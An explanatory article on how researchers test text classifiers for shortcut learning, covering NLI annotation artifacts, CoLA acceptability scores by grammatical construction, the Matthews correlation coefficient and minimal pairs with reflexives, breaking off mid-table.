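# Testing text classifiers with negation, reflexives, quantifiers and long sentences

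## Text classifiers and the shortcuts they can learn

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text one label from a fixed set. Examples include spam filters and systems that sort customer reviews into favorable and unfavorable or flag abusive comments for a moderator. Nearly all of them learn from examples that people have labeled. Developers then measure how often the program is right on other labeled examples. A high score can mislead, because the program may have learned which words happen to go with each label but little about what sentences mean. Researchers check for this with sentences that each test one point of grammar, such as negation ("not", "nobody"), reflexive pronouns ("herself") or quantifiers ("most", "fewer than five").

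### Tasks and models

Four tasks recur in this research. In acceptability classification, the label records whether a native speaker would find a sentence well formed. "The cats are asleep" is acceptable and "The cats is asleep" is not. In natural language inference (NLI), the label records whether one sentence, the premise, entails a second sentence, the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). If the premise is "A soccer game with multiple males playing", the hypothesis "Some men are playing a sport" must be true, so the label is entailment. Sentiment classification separates praise from complaint. For example, "Awesome mouthfeel" in a beer review is positive. Hate-speech detection, like the broader task of toxicity detection, must distinguish "Immigrants are vermin" from "My parents are immigrants".

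Inside the classifier, each label receives a numerical score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) sets this out for NLI, with $r_j$ as the score of label $j$:

$$\hat{p}_j = \frac{e^{r_j}}{\sum_i e^{r_i}}$$

Scores of 2, 1 and 0 for entailment, neutral and contradiction become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the classifier outputs "entailment". Training adjusts the network's weights over many passes through the examples to reduce the average cross-entropy loss. For a single example, the loss is $-\log \hat{p}$, where $\hat{p}$ is the probability the classifier gives to the correct label. Here the loss is 0.41 if entailment is correct and 2.41 if contradiction is. The network can learn to use any feature of the text that helps lower the average loss, even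 a stray word, because the loss depends only on the probability of the correct label and not on whether the sentence's meaning produced it.

The oldest neural classifiers in this literature are recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time and update an internal vector after each word. BERT-type encoders, named after a model Google released in 2018, process all the words together. As *Natural Language Processing Models for Robust Document Categorization* (2026) explains, BERT first learns from unlabeled text by predicting masked words (pre-training); developers then add an output layer for their labels and train the model further on examples of their task (fine-tuning). RoBERTa is a closely related model with longer pre-training.

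Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, need no such training, since a user can ask them for a label. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) gave eight of them a premise and a hypothesis and asked for a one-word answer: entailment, neutral or contradiction. Where they could compute the model's probabilities themselves, they took the most probable of the answer words as the prediction, so the output is again a choice from a fixed set.

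Encoders are still in use. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026) reports that fine-tuned encoders match and often beat prompted language models, at a tenth to a hundredth of the cost. In *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages*, Kuzman Pungeršek, Rupnik and colleagues (2025) found that prompted models often do as well as encoders or better, but still recommend encoders for labeling text in bulk.

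### Why an ordinary test set cannot tell

Developers usually split their labeled examples at random into a training set and a test set. The test sentences are then new, but they contain the same patterns as the training data, including the accidental ones.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates the consequence with a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network had learned these positions, so it did very well on new pictures with the same layout but dropped to random guessing once the shapes moved elsewhere. At least three rules fit the training pictures: go by shape, go by position, or count white pixels (the moons were smaller). No test set with the same layout can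 distinguish these rules.

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the task is about. Researchers disagree about which cues count as shortcuts, but some cases are clear. In *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024) deliberately created one by inserting the word "honestly" into Yelp reviews of restaurants and shops. They added it to every five-star review, three quarters of the four-star ones, half of the three-star ones, a quarter of the two-star ones and none of the one-star ones. A BERT model fine-tuned on these reviews reached 63.4 percent accuracy on test reviews with the same pattern. When the pattern was reversed, so that "honestly" went with low ratings, accuracy fell to 36.4 percent. In the same experiment on short texts with four emotion labels, BERT's accuracy fell from 91.4 to 20.3 percent. In both cases, accuracy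 on test data with the original pattern did not show how far it would fall when the pattern was reversed. Larger models from Meta's Llama family, which are now old, were not reliably more robust.

### SNLI and MultiNLI

The best-documented shortcuts got into the data by accident. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus, SNLI, to provide enough NLI examples to train neural networks. Existing collections of comparable quality held a few thousand at most, while SNLI has 570,152 pairs. The premises were photo captions, and about 2,500 paid online workers wrote three hypotheses for each: one definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one definitely false. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman,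 2017) repeated the procedure with premises from ten genres, including fiction, government reports and telephone calls, to create MultiNLI, which has 433,000 pairs.

Workers paid to write many sentences about other people's captions tend to develop habits. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) identified several and called the traces they leave in the data annotation artifacts. Workers often used a negation word to write a contradiction. For the SNLI premise "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock", the worker's contradiction says that she is *not* taking money for any of her sticks. Workers also wrote contradictions in which people were asleep, since sleeping contradicts nearly any activity in a photograph. Entailed hypotheses replaced specific words with general ones ("animal" for "dog"), while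 neutral ones added a purpose or a cause. Some of these habits came from the instructions, which used a sample premise about two dogs running through a field. The sample entailment was "There are animals outdoors", and the neutral sample had puppies running "to catch a stick".

Hypothesis length also varied with the label. In SNLI, the median neutral hypothesis had 9 tokens (words and punctuation marks), while 60 percent of entailed hypotheses had 7 or fewer. Half of all hypotheses with at least 12 tokens were neutral. The pattern was weaker in MultiNLI.

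To measure how much a classifier could gain from such habits, Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple one, which sees only which words and two-word sequences occur, on the hypotheses alone. The task is impossible without the premise, so on an artifact-free dataset such a classifier should score about the same as one that always gives the most common label, which is about 34 percent on SNLI and 35 on MultiNLI. It scored 67.0 percent on SNLI and 53.9 and 52.3 percent on MultiNLI's two test sets. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) independently did the same with a recurrent network and got 69.0 percent on SNLI and about 55 on MultiNLI. Their hypothesis-only classifier beat the most-common-label score on six of the ten datasets they tested. Some of that gain may come from legitimate background knowledge. In one of the ten,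 a classifier could tell that "Experts were sentient" is true and "The campaign was sentient" is false without reading anything else.

Like text from crowd workers, text from language models contains patterns that classifiers can use as shortcuts. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) gave the SNLI instructions to three language models, including GPT-4, and trained hypothesis-only BERT classifiers on the resulting text. The classifiers scored 86 to 96 percent, compared with 72 percent on the original human-written dataset. The phrase "swimming in a pool" appeared more than 10,000 times in GPT-4's text.

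More careful writing helps reduce these shortcuts. In the Indonesian dataset *IndoNLI* (2021), the three words most typical of contradiction were all negation words in hypotheses written by lay people, but only one of the three was a negation word in hypotheses written by experts. *SEA-NLI* (2026), on Southeast Asian culture, reports that two general instruction-tuned language models scored 21 to 29 percent when given only the hypothesis, below the 33.3 percent expected from random guessing. A classifier trained on the dataset's own hypotheses would be a stricter test.

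### One cue in numbers

Poliak and colleagues measure how strongly a word $w$ gives away a label $l$ by a conditional probability, which is a simple ratio of counts:

$$p(l \mid w) = \frac{\mathrm{count}(w, l)}{\mathrm{count}(w)}$$

They found a value of 1.00 for "Nobody" and contradiction in SNLI, over 52 occurrences. Proebsting and Poliak counted over a larger portion of the corpus and got 0.93, over 592 occurrences.

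The following counts are invented. Suppose a training set holds 3,000 pairs, 1,000 for each label, and the word "not" turns up in the hypotheses like this:

| Label | With "not" | Without "not" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |
| Neutral | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |
| Contradiction | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |
| All | 400 | 2,600 | 3,000 |

The probability of contradiction given "not" is 300/400, or 0.75. A classifier that uses only this cue outputs "contradiction" whenever the hypothesis contains "not" and otherwise "entailment", the most common label among the remaining pairs. It labels 300 + 960 = 1,260 pairs correctly without using the premises. That is 42 percent, compared with 33.3 percent by chance. Its accuracy would be about the same on a fresh test set from the same source, and a classifier that combines hundreds of such cues can reach the 67 percent that Gururangan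 and colleagues found.

A shortcut is more troubling in a classifier that is otherwise accurate. Suppose a classifier correctly labels every pair without "not" but labels all 400 pairs with "not" as contradictions. It gets all 100 pairs that contain "not" but have another label wrong. Its accuracy on the full 3,000 pairs is still 96.7 percent, so few developers would look for a fault.

Such pairs are also scarce in the real data. Williams and colleagues found that 48 percent of MultiNLI's development examples with negation are contradictions, compared with about a third of all examples. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) reports that only 1,521 of the 206,175 pairs in one training split, or 0.7 percent, are entailments containing "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing".

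### From a cue in the data to a cue in use

A high hypothesis-only score shows that a dataset contains a shortcut, but not whether a classifier that sees both sentences uses it. To investigate this, Gururangan and colleagues split the test sets into pairs that their hypothesis-only classifier got right ("easy") and pairs that it got wrong ("hard"). The best of three leading NLI models of 2018 scored 93.4 percent on the easy part of SNLI and 72.7 percent on the hard part. The gap is consistent with heavy use of shortcuts, but the hard pairs may also be harder for reasons unrelated to shortcuts. They also still contain artifacts, because removing the contradictions that contain "no" makes "no" a sign of the other two labels.

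Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, tested more directly whether classifiers rely on shortcuts. They collected ten surface patterns that are associated with a label in MultiNLI, had a language model edit each pattern out of sample pairs while keeping the correct label, and measured whether the classifier's probability for the associated label fell. BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa on six. Neither model relied on the pattern of "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, although it multiplied the odds of its label by ten in the data. So correlation in the training set is a poor guide to what a particular model has learned. In toxicity detection, six of the ten patterns they found contained words for groups of people, and both models relied on all ten, at least when the edits removed co-occurring patterns together.

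The best evidence on models more current than BERT and RoBERTa is from Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, who deleted all the nouns from NLI pairs and measured the share of above-chance accuracy that remained. RoBERTa's accuracy on MultiNLI, for instance, fell from 87.8 to 72.8 percent. Chance is 33.3 percent, so RoBERTa kept 39.5 of its 54.5 points above chance, or 72 percent. To rule out that language models had memorized the benchmark, they used new pairs based on Wikipedia text from after September 1, 2026. Some pairs imitated MultiNLI's style, and the others avoided its known cues. Without nouns, all eight models kept more of their above-chance accuracy on the imitations (50 to 75 percent) than on the other pairs (37 to 57 percent). When only nouns and verbs remained, which removes words like "not" and "never", all seven models tested kept more on the pairs that avoided the cues.

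So language models of 2026 can use the old cues, but they do not seem to depend on them. All eight scored between 93 and 98 percent on intact pairs without the cues. The exact figures should be read with some caution, because the new pairs were fairly easy and most were checked by only one volunteer each.

### Where cue and meaning disagree

A shortcut and the real solution agree on most ordinary sentences, so a test needs sentences on which they give different answers. Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018) found one while sorting the errors of a strong recurrent model for *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*. The premise is "Enthusiasm for Disney's Broadway production of The Lion King dwindles", and the hypothesis is that the production "is no longer enthusiastically attended". The premise entails the hypothesis, but the model labelled the pair a contradiction, as a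 classifier that relies on the word "no" would. Negation words accounted for 13 percent of the errors in their sample. Naik and colleagues then built test sets around the weaknesses they had found, including one that appends an irrelevant negation to every hypothesis.

Pairs like the one about *The Lion King* don't make a sound test on their own, because a classifier that answered "entailment" to everything would get all of them right. So would one that had learned the opposite shortcut and treated "no longer" as a sign of entailment. The test also needs pairs in which the negation does produce a contradiction, and pairs with the same labels but no negation. Ravuru and Srivastava use a comparison of this kind to screen their patterns. They take examples whose correct label is not contradiction and check whether the model answers "contradiction" more often when the cue is present than when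 it is absent.

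## Sorting an existing test set by grammatical feature

The easiest way to test a classifier on negation or reflexives is to reuse a test set that already has correct labels. Researchers tag each sentence for the constructions it contains, then compute the classifier's score separately for each construction. The same tags can be used to test later classifiers. The best-known tagged test set comes from the Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability (CoLA), which *Neural Network Acceptability Judgments* (Warstadt, Singh and Bowman, 2018) introduced for acceptability classification.

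### Where the sentences and labels come from

Linguists support their claims about grammar with example sentences, and put an asterisk in front of those that a native speaker would reject. Warstadt and colleagues collected 10,657 of these examples from 23 publications, including several textbooks, a reference work on English verbs and a 1967 dissertation on the limits of question formation. The collection is 70.5 percent acceptable sentences, such as "They can sing". The rest have faults in the form of a word ("Maryann should leaving"), in the syntax ("What did Bill buy potatoes and?") or in the meaning ("Kim persuaded it to rain").

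The labels are the original linguists' own judgments wherever possible. Fewer than 3 percent of the examples had an in-between mark. Warstadt and colleagues dropped those with a single question mark and counted those with stronger doubts as unacceptable. They also left out four kinds of starred example:

- sentences that are odd only because of how the world works ("Bill fell off the ladder in an hour")
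- sentences that are fine but cannot have a particular meaning ("He loves John", where "he" is John)
- sentences that break only a schoolroom rule ("Prepositions are good to end sentences with")
- sentences with impossible words ("arrivable")

The training set has 8,551 sentences from 17 of the publications. The development set, which researchers use to check a classifier while developing it, has 527 sentences from the same 17 publications and 516 from the other six. A classifier that has only learned patterns specific to the first 17 publications should do worse on the 516 sentences from the other six.

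To test how reproducible the labels are, Warstadt and colleagues asked five linguistics PhD students, all native speakers, to judge 200 of the sentences. The students agreed with the published labels 86.1 percent of the time on average, and their majority vote disagreed with about 13 percent of the labels. Warstadt and colleagues attribute one or two of those 13 percentage points to errors in scanning the publications, and the rest to missing context or differences of dialect. AlMarri (2026), in *Zero-Dimensional Attention Topology for Linguistic Acceptability*, found 11 sentences that occur in the training set twice, once with each label. Some of these inconsistencies may arise because there are only two labels. *Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules* (2025) cites a study by Juzek in which people's judgments of part of CoLA were systematically graded.

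### Why accuracy misleads, and the MCC

A program that calls every sentence acceptable is right about 70 percent of the time on CoLA. Researchers therefore score it with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026), in *M-GATE*, write out as follows:

$$\mathrm{MCC} = \frac{TP \times TN - FP \times FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

For CoLA, $TP$ is the number of acceptable sentences the classifier accepts, and $TN$ is the number of unacceptable ones it rejects. $FP$ is the number of unacceptable sentences it accepts, and $FN$ is the number of acceptable ones it rejects. The score is 1 if every answer is right and −1 if every answer is wrong. If the classifier gives the same answer to everything, the formula becomes 0/0, and by convention the score is 0.

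Here are four invented classifiers on 1,000 sentences, 700 of them acceptable:

| Classifier | Acceptable sentences accepted | Unacceptable sentences rejected | Accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 700 of 700 | 0 of 300 | 70% | 0 |
| Accepts 70 percent at random | 490 of 700 | 90 of 300 | 58% | 0 |
| Lenient | 650 of 700 | 150 of 300 | 80% | 0.49 |
| Strict | 560 of 700 | 240 of 300 | 80% | 0.57 |

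The first two classifiers ignore the sentence, yet their accuracies differ by 12 points. The last two have the same accuracy, but the lenient one has a lower MCC because it misses half of the unacceptable sentences.

Accuracy can make a real classifier look only modestly better than accepting every sentence. AlMarri re-scored a fine-tuned BERT on the part of the development set that shares its sources with the training set, after removing duplicates. BERT was right 83.5 percent of the time, compared with 69.3 percent for accepting every sentence, but its MCC was 0.599, compared with 0. AlMarri also trained two classifiers on measures of length alone. Both accepted every sentence, so a simple rule based on length does not work as a shortcut here.

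### Scores by construction

For *Linguistic Analysis of Pretrained Sentence Encoders with Acceptability Judgments* (2019), either Warstadt or Bowman tagged all 1,043 development sentences by hand, using 13 broad features that divide into 59 narrower ones. The narrower features include negation (111 sentences), quantifiers (139) and reflexives with an antecedent in the same sentence (60). Most sentences have several tags, with an average of 3.22 broad features. For instance, "The magazines were sent by Mary to herself" contains a passive, a phrase with "by" and a reflexive. Sentences with nothing of interest, like "Bo ate an apple", got the tag "simple".

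They then compared three classifiers, all of which are now history. The oldest was a recurrent network that reads the sentence in both directions. The other two were BERT, in its larger version, and GPT, the 2018 OpenAI model from which ChatGPT descends. Warstadt and Bowman trained each of them 20 times from different random starting points, and threw out five BERT runs that had collapsed to an MCC of 0. On CoLA's test set the average scores were:

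| | Average MCC |
|---|---|
| Recurrent network | 0.320 |
| GPT | 0.528 |
| BERT | 0.582 |
| Human judges | 0.697 |

All three classifiers did best on the simple sentences. They scored only slightly below their overall scores on sentences with less usual sets of subjects and objects, such as passives ("The book was read") and verbs with two objects ("Sue gave Dan a book"). Questions and relative clauses were hard for all of them. Warstadt and Bowman suggest that the difficulty comes from the distance between related words. In "What do you think I ate?", "what" is the object of "ate", and a classifier has to connect these words from opposite ends of the sentence to see that nothing is missing. Embedding one clause in another does not seem to be the problem by itself, since the classifiers scored higher on embedded statements ("I think Bo's crazy") than on embedded questions ("I know who you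 are").

GPT and BERT had an especially large lead over the recurrent network on reflexives ("Bo tries to love himself") and on displaced phrases ("Bo practiced on the train an important presentation"). In both, words that belong together are separated. GPT and BERT use a mechanism called attention, which relates words directly however far apart they are, while a recurrent network passes information along from word to word. Warstadt and Bowman think this may partly explain the lead. That's plausible, but the comparison can't confirm it, because the models also differed in their pre-training, and the recurrent network's weights stayed fixed while those of GPT and BERT were adjusted during training on CoLA. On optional modifiers ("Sue exercises in the morning"), GPT and BERT had no advantage.

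Warstadt and Bowman note that GPT's and BERT's scores fell steadily as sentences got longer. They don't single out negation or quantifiers as unusually easy or hard.

### What a group score can hide

A tag records that a sentence contains a construction, but not whether that construction affects the label. One unacceptable sentence in the set mentions a book that José "didn't read for class" and ends "and which book Lilly did it for him". It contains a negation, but "did it" is what makes it unacceptable. A classifier could label this sentence correctly while ignoring negation, or get it wrong despite handling negation perfectly. For this reason, Warstadt and Bowman call their results purely correlational.

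The groups also overlap, sometimes because of grammar (a phrase with "by" usually comes with a passive) and sometimes because of where the sentences came from. Embedded questions often occur with ellipsis (leaving out words that the reader can supply), largely because one of the publications is an article about sentences like "I saw someone, but I don't know who". A low score on embedded questions could therefore come from difficulty with ellipsis, or with that article's sentences. AlMarri's re-scoring suggests that the source matters a good deal. BERT's MCC ranged from 0.104 to 0.711 across the six publications it had not trained on, and was 0.545 overall. AlMarri resampled individual sentences to get a 95 percent interval of 0.464 to 0.623 for the overall score. Resampling whole publications widened the interval to 0.290 to 0.673, although this estimate is rough because there are only six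 publications.

Scores for small groups are also noisy. Suppose that 42 of the 60 sentences with reflexives are acceptable and 18 are not. A classifier that accepts 38 of the acceptable sentences and rejects 12 of the unacceptable ones has an MCC of 0.59. If it rejects 10 instead of 12, its MCC is 0.50. Those two sentences change the MCC by more than the gap between GPT and BERT on the test set. Warstadt and Bowman therefore don't discuss any feature with fewer than 50 sentences, and they trust the broad features more than the narrow ones.

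The MCC also depends on the share of sentences in a group that are acceptable, which varies from 57 to 85 percent across CoLA's source publications. A classifier that accepts 90 percent of acceptable sentences and rejects 60 percent of unacceptable ones scores 0.53 on a group in which 60 percent are acceptable, and 0.47 on a group in which 85 percent are. So a small difference between two groups doesn't necessarily mean that the classifier handles one construction worse than the other.

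The cause of even a large and reliable difference is uncertain. Warstadt and Bowman point out that a classifier may do badly on a construction because of gaps in its pre-training, or because CoLA's training sentences make that contrast hard to learn. They recommend following up with generated sentences that vary one thing at a time and hold length and word choice constant.

### Starting from the errors

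In *Sentiment analysis is not solved!*, Barnes, Øvrelid and Velldal (2019) trained four kinds of classifier on six sentiment datasets covering news, tweets, microblogs and reviews of films, hotels and products. One was BERT, two used recurrent networks, and the fourth was a simple model based only on which words occur. They collected the test sentences that all four got wrong, and only then tagged those sentences for 18 phenomena.

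Tagging showed that 277 of these shared errors, about a quarter, were mistakes in the dataset's own labels, which a score alone would not have revealed. Removing them left 836 sentences. The most common tags were for sentences with no sentiment (214), sentences that mix praise and complaint (185) and non-standard spelling (180). Tags for idioms (132), negation (97) and sarcasm or irony (58) were less common.

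This procedure shows what goes wrong, including problems a grammarian might not think of, such as hashtags. But it counts errors without measuring error rates, so the 97 misclassified sentences with negation would be unremarkable if negation were just as common among the sentences the classifiers got right. To investigate this, Barnes and colleagues compared correctly and incorrectly classified sentences that contain negation. The negation word and the sentiment word were about equally far apart in both groups (2.5 and 2.7 words on average), and no particular negation word stood out as harder.

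The correctly and incorrectly classified cases differed in how often the negation was relevant. In "I had never been there before, but the food was wonderful", for example, "never" does not affect "wonderful", which lies outside its scope. Such irrelevant negations made up 80 percent of the correctly classified cases and only 25 percent of the incorrectly classified ones. Barnes and colleagues conclude that the classifiers had learned to ignore most negation. This finding is much more useful than a single score for "sentences with negation", which would combine relevant and irrelevant negations and could be fairly high if most were irrelevant.

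They also used the 836 sentences to compare two versions of BERT. One trained on 8,544 sentences from film reviews, and the other on 155,019 labeled phrases from the same data, so that it could learn how the sentiment of a phrase depends on its parts. Training on phrases raised accuracy on sentences with negation from 23.9 to 38.6 percent, but lowered it from 33.3 to 24.4 percent on sentences with verbs like "abandon" and "reject", which turn something positive into something negative. Accuracy on all 836 sentences rose from 23.0 to 31.1 percent, and on the ordinary film-review test set from 53.0 to 55.1 percent.

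Part of the larger gain comes from how Barnes and colleagues chose the sentences. Of the 836 sentences, 361 come from the film reviews and were included because the sentence-trained BERT had misclassified them. That model therefore scores zero on them, and no other version could do worse. A set of one model's errors is useful for finding problems but unreliable for measuring how much a new model improves on the old one.

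### Language models of 2025 and 2026

Recent scores on CoLA mostly come from papers about new encoders, which report it as part of GLUE, a standard set of tasks for comparing such models. These papers usually multiply the MCC by 100. *ModernELECTRA* (2026) lists 65.1 for ModernBERT, an updated BERT with 149 million parameters (adjustable weights). That is somewhat below the PhD students' average of 69.7 on this scale, although the students judged only 200 of the sentences. Such scores are slightly inflated compared with the 2019 averages because the usual practice, as *ModernELECTRA* explains for its own results, is to try many training settings and report the best development score.

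A larger model is not necessarily better at this. *Q3R* (2025) reports a score of 61.8 for a Llama model with about a billion parameters, fine-tuned by training only a small number of added weights.

A score well above 71 is hard to interpret. The majority vote of the five students had an MCC of 0.713, so a classifier that beats it agrees with the linguists' labels more closely than native speakers with training in linguistics do. Part of that advantage could come from a better grasp of English, and part from having learned particular authors' judgments. *NeoBERT* (2025) argues similarly that GLUE as a whole encourages overfitting, or learning the peculiarities of the data, because its datasets are small and its labels are occasionally ambiguous. In *UltraBERT*, Park, Lee and Kang (2026) leave CoLA out of one comparison of training methods because they regard it as a confounder.

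Results for language models without fine-tuning are more mixed. In *QFrCoLA* (2025), several small open models, including versions of Mistral and Llama, scored between about −0.04 and 0.15 on CoLA's development sentences, while a fine-tuned BERT reached 0.639 on the sources it had trained on and 0.544 on the others. However, *Large language models have learned to use language* (2025) cites earlier work by its authors in which ChatGPT-4 judged grammaticality better than people did. It also offers an explanation for some of the failures. Models that have only learned to predict text seem unable to give explicit judgments, but they gain the ability after fine-tuning on even a small set of instructions, none of which concern grammar. That can't be the whole explanation, since the instruction-tuned Mistral and Llama in *QFrCoLA* also scored near zero.

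A model that answers badly may still contain the relevant information. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, studied six open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, none of them instruction-tuned. They measured how often a randomly chosen acceptable CoLA sentence scored higher than a randomly chosen unacceptable one, where chance is 50 percent. When the score was the model's probability for the sentence, adjusted for length, the result was about 62 to 70 percent. They then trained a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, to distinguish ordinary sentences from copies with words inserted, deleted or shuffled. Although the probe never trained on CoLA, it ranked the acceptable sentence higher about 74 to 82 percent of the time. So these models represent something about acceptability that their sentence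 probabilities largely obscure, because a probability also reflects how common the words are and how plausible the meaning is.

None of these works tests the strongest language models of 2026 on CoLA. The recent encoder scores are overall figures, so they don't show whether questions are still harder than simple sentences.

Burkert and colleagues tested 53 language models, released between May 2024 and June 2026, on a related task. Linguists supplied 100 sentences for each of 30 languages, half of them with an error, and the models had to judge whether each sentence contained one. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had an average MCC of only 0.36, and most were near zero. The most common mistake was to accept a faulty sentence. These scores don't show that the models are worse at grammar than the BERT of 2019, because the sentences were chosen to be hard. Burkert and colleagues considered only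 sentences that at least two of five language models had misjudged, and then kept the hardest. This is again selection by error, and it explains how one model could score −0.34, far worse than guessing. Some of the English sentences also depend on formal usage, such as the subjunctive in "it is important that he go", whereas CoLA leaves out violations of rules that people learn only by explicit teaching.

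## Minimal pairs, worked through with reflexives

Overlapping causes complicate scores on tagged groups like Warstadt and Bowman's, so researchers generate sentences that differ in only one respect. They write a template, such as "The [noun] [verb] [reflexive]", and a list of words for each slot, and a program produces every combination.

Two sentences form a minimal pair if they differ in one controlled respect and should receive different judgments. An example is "The senators embarrassed themselves" and "The senators embarrassed herself". Only the reflexive differs, so it must be the reason if a classifier accepts one sentence and rejects the other. But the classifier might accept any sentence with "themselves" without checking agreement, so the test should also include "The senator embarrassed herself" and "The senator embarrassed themselves", where the labels are reversed.

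### Agreement within the clause

An English reflexive must agree with its antecedent in person, number and gender, and the antecedent must normally be in the same clause. *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models* (Marvin and Linzen, 2018) illustrates the clause condition with "The bankers thought the pilot embarrassed himself". Here "themselves" would be wrong because the bankers are outside the reflexive's clause, even though a pilot can embarrass bankers. In "The manager that the architects like doubted himself", "themselves" would also be wrong, because the architects are inside a relative clause and the subject of "doubted" is the manager.

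The extra nouns make it possible to tell grammar from word position. Here is what three different rules would put in the gap:

| Sentence | Grammar | Nearest noun | First noun |
|---|---|---|---|
| The senators embarrassed … | themselves | themselves | themselves |
| The bankers thought the pilot embarrassed … | himself | himself | themselves |
| The manager that the architects like doubted … | himself | themselves | himself |

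A model using any of the three rules passes on the sentence about the senators. A model that picks the first noun fails on the sentence about the bankers, and one that picks the nearest noun fails on the sentence about the manager. These two sentences only work as tests if the two nouns in each differ in number or gender. In "The manager that the architect likes doubted himself", picking the nearest noun gives the right answer by accident.

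The labels are a little less certain than the rule suggests. Many English speakers use "themselves" for one person of unspecified gender, and they may find "the pilot embarrassed themselves" normal.

### CoLA's 144 reflexive sentences

Warstadt and colleagues generated five small test sets for their CoLA classifiers, in addition to the sentences from linguistics publications. The reflexive set combines 4 verbs, 6 subject pronouns and 6 reflexives, which gives 144 sentences. "I amused myself" is acceptable, while "I amused yourself" and the other four combinations with "I amused" are not. Each subject matches only one of the six reflexives, so 24 of the 144 sentences are acceptable.

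The other four sets test word order ("Bo read the book", "Bo the book read"), questions ("What did John fry?", "What did John fry the potato?"), whether a verb can be used without naming the cause of an event ("The bubble popped", "The bubble blew") and subject-verb agreement ("My friend has to go", "My friend have to go"). Warstadt and colleagues kept the sentences very simple and expected most people to get them all right.

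They tested four classifiers, all recurrent networks with training on CoLA. They also tested a recurrent language model that had learned only from ordinary text, and used CoLA just to choose the cut-off between acceptable and unacceptable. These are the MCCs:

| Contrast | Four classifiers | Language model with cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Word order | 0.381 to 0.988 | 0.801 |
| Questions | 0.000 to 0.184 | 0.601 |
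| Leaving out the cause | 0.449 to 0.633 | 0.270 |
| Subject-verb agreement | 0.098 to 0.302 | 0.599 |
| Reflexives | −0.020 to 0.150 | 0.152 |

One classifier had almost mastered word order, but none did well on reflexives. Warstadt and colleagues suspect that CoLA has too few examples of agreement errors. They estimate that about 6 percent of its sentences contain errors in word form.

The rest of the table gives this explanation some support. CoLA has many sentences that test which subjects and objects a verb can take, and the classifiers beat the language model on that contrast. The language model did much better than the classifiers on subject-verb agreement, as expected if a model can learn agreement from ordinary text but not from CoLA. But the language model also failed on reflexives, so a gap in CoLA can't fully explain the failures on reflexives.

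### How low is 0.15?

Some simple rules make good yardsticks for these scores. The counts below follow from the design of the set:

| Rule | Good sentences accepted (of 24) | Bad sentences accepted (of 120) | Accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject everything | 0 | 0 | 83% | 0 |
| Check number only | 24 | 56 | 61% | 0.40 |
| Check person only | 24 | 32 | 78% | 0.56 |
| Check number and person | 24 | 8 | 94% | 0.84 |

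Rejecting everything is right 120 times out of 144, but its MCC is 0, as for any classifier that always gives the same answer.

Checking only number takes a little more counting. If "you" is singular, there are four singular subjects (I, you, he, she) and four singular reflexives, which makes 16 combinations that match. The two plural subjects and two plural reflexives make another 4. That is 20 combinations for each verb, or 80 accepted sentences in all. All 24 good sentences are among them, along with 56 bad ones such as "I amused herself". The rule correctly rejects the remaining 64, so it is right 88 times out of 144, and its MCC is

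$$\frac{24 \times 64 - 56 \times 0}{\sqrt{80 \times 24 \times 120 \times 64}} = \frac{1536}{3840} = 0.40$$

A program that ignores person and gender would therefore have scored much higher than every model Warstadt and colleagues tested. Accuracy would not have shown this, since the number rule's accuracy is 22 points lower than that of rejecting every sentence. A classifier gets an MCC of about 0.15 if it accepts half of the good sentences and 30 percent of the bad ones.

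Failing this test is more informative than passing it would be. The sentences contain no second noun or pronoun that could be mistaken for the antecedent, so a classifier could get all 144 right by memorizing that "I" goes with "myself", "she" with "herself" and so on, without using clause structure.

### Judging one sentence or choosing between two

CoLA's generated sets ask for a verdict on each sentence separately. Most later work gives a language model both members of a pair and checks which one gets the higher probability. The model computes the probability of a sentence $s$ word by word, from left to right:

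$$P(s) = \prod_{i} P(w_i \mid w_1, \ldots, w_{i-1})$$

Each additional word multiplies a sentence's probability by a number below 1, so long sentences get low probabilities even if they are flawless. Rare words also lower the probability. No fixed cut-off can therefore separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Marvin and Linzen explain in a footnote that this is because there are infinitely many grammatical sentences. The probabilities of all sentences add up to 1, so fewer than a thousand sentences can have a probability above 0.001, and a similar limit applies to any other cut-off above 0.

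In a pair, most of this cancels out. If the two sentences differ only in the last word, all the earlier factors are identical, and the comparison comes down to whether

$$P(\text{himself} \mid \text{the pilot embarrassed}) > P(\text{themselves} \mid \text{the pilot embarrassed})$$

The score is the percentage of pairs that the model gets right, and guessing earns 50.

A high pair score does not make a model a good judge of single sentences, as four invented log-probabilities show:

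| Sentence | Acceptable? | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| The pilot embarrassed himself | yes | −22 |
| The pilot embarrassed themselves | no | −25 |
| The surgeon's elderly neighbor embarrassed himself | yes | −41 |
| The surgeon's elderly neighbor embarrassed themselves | no | −43 |

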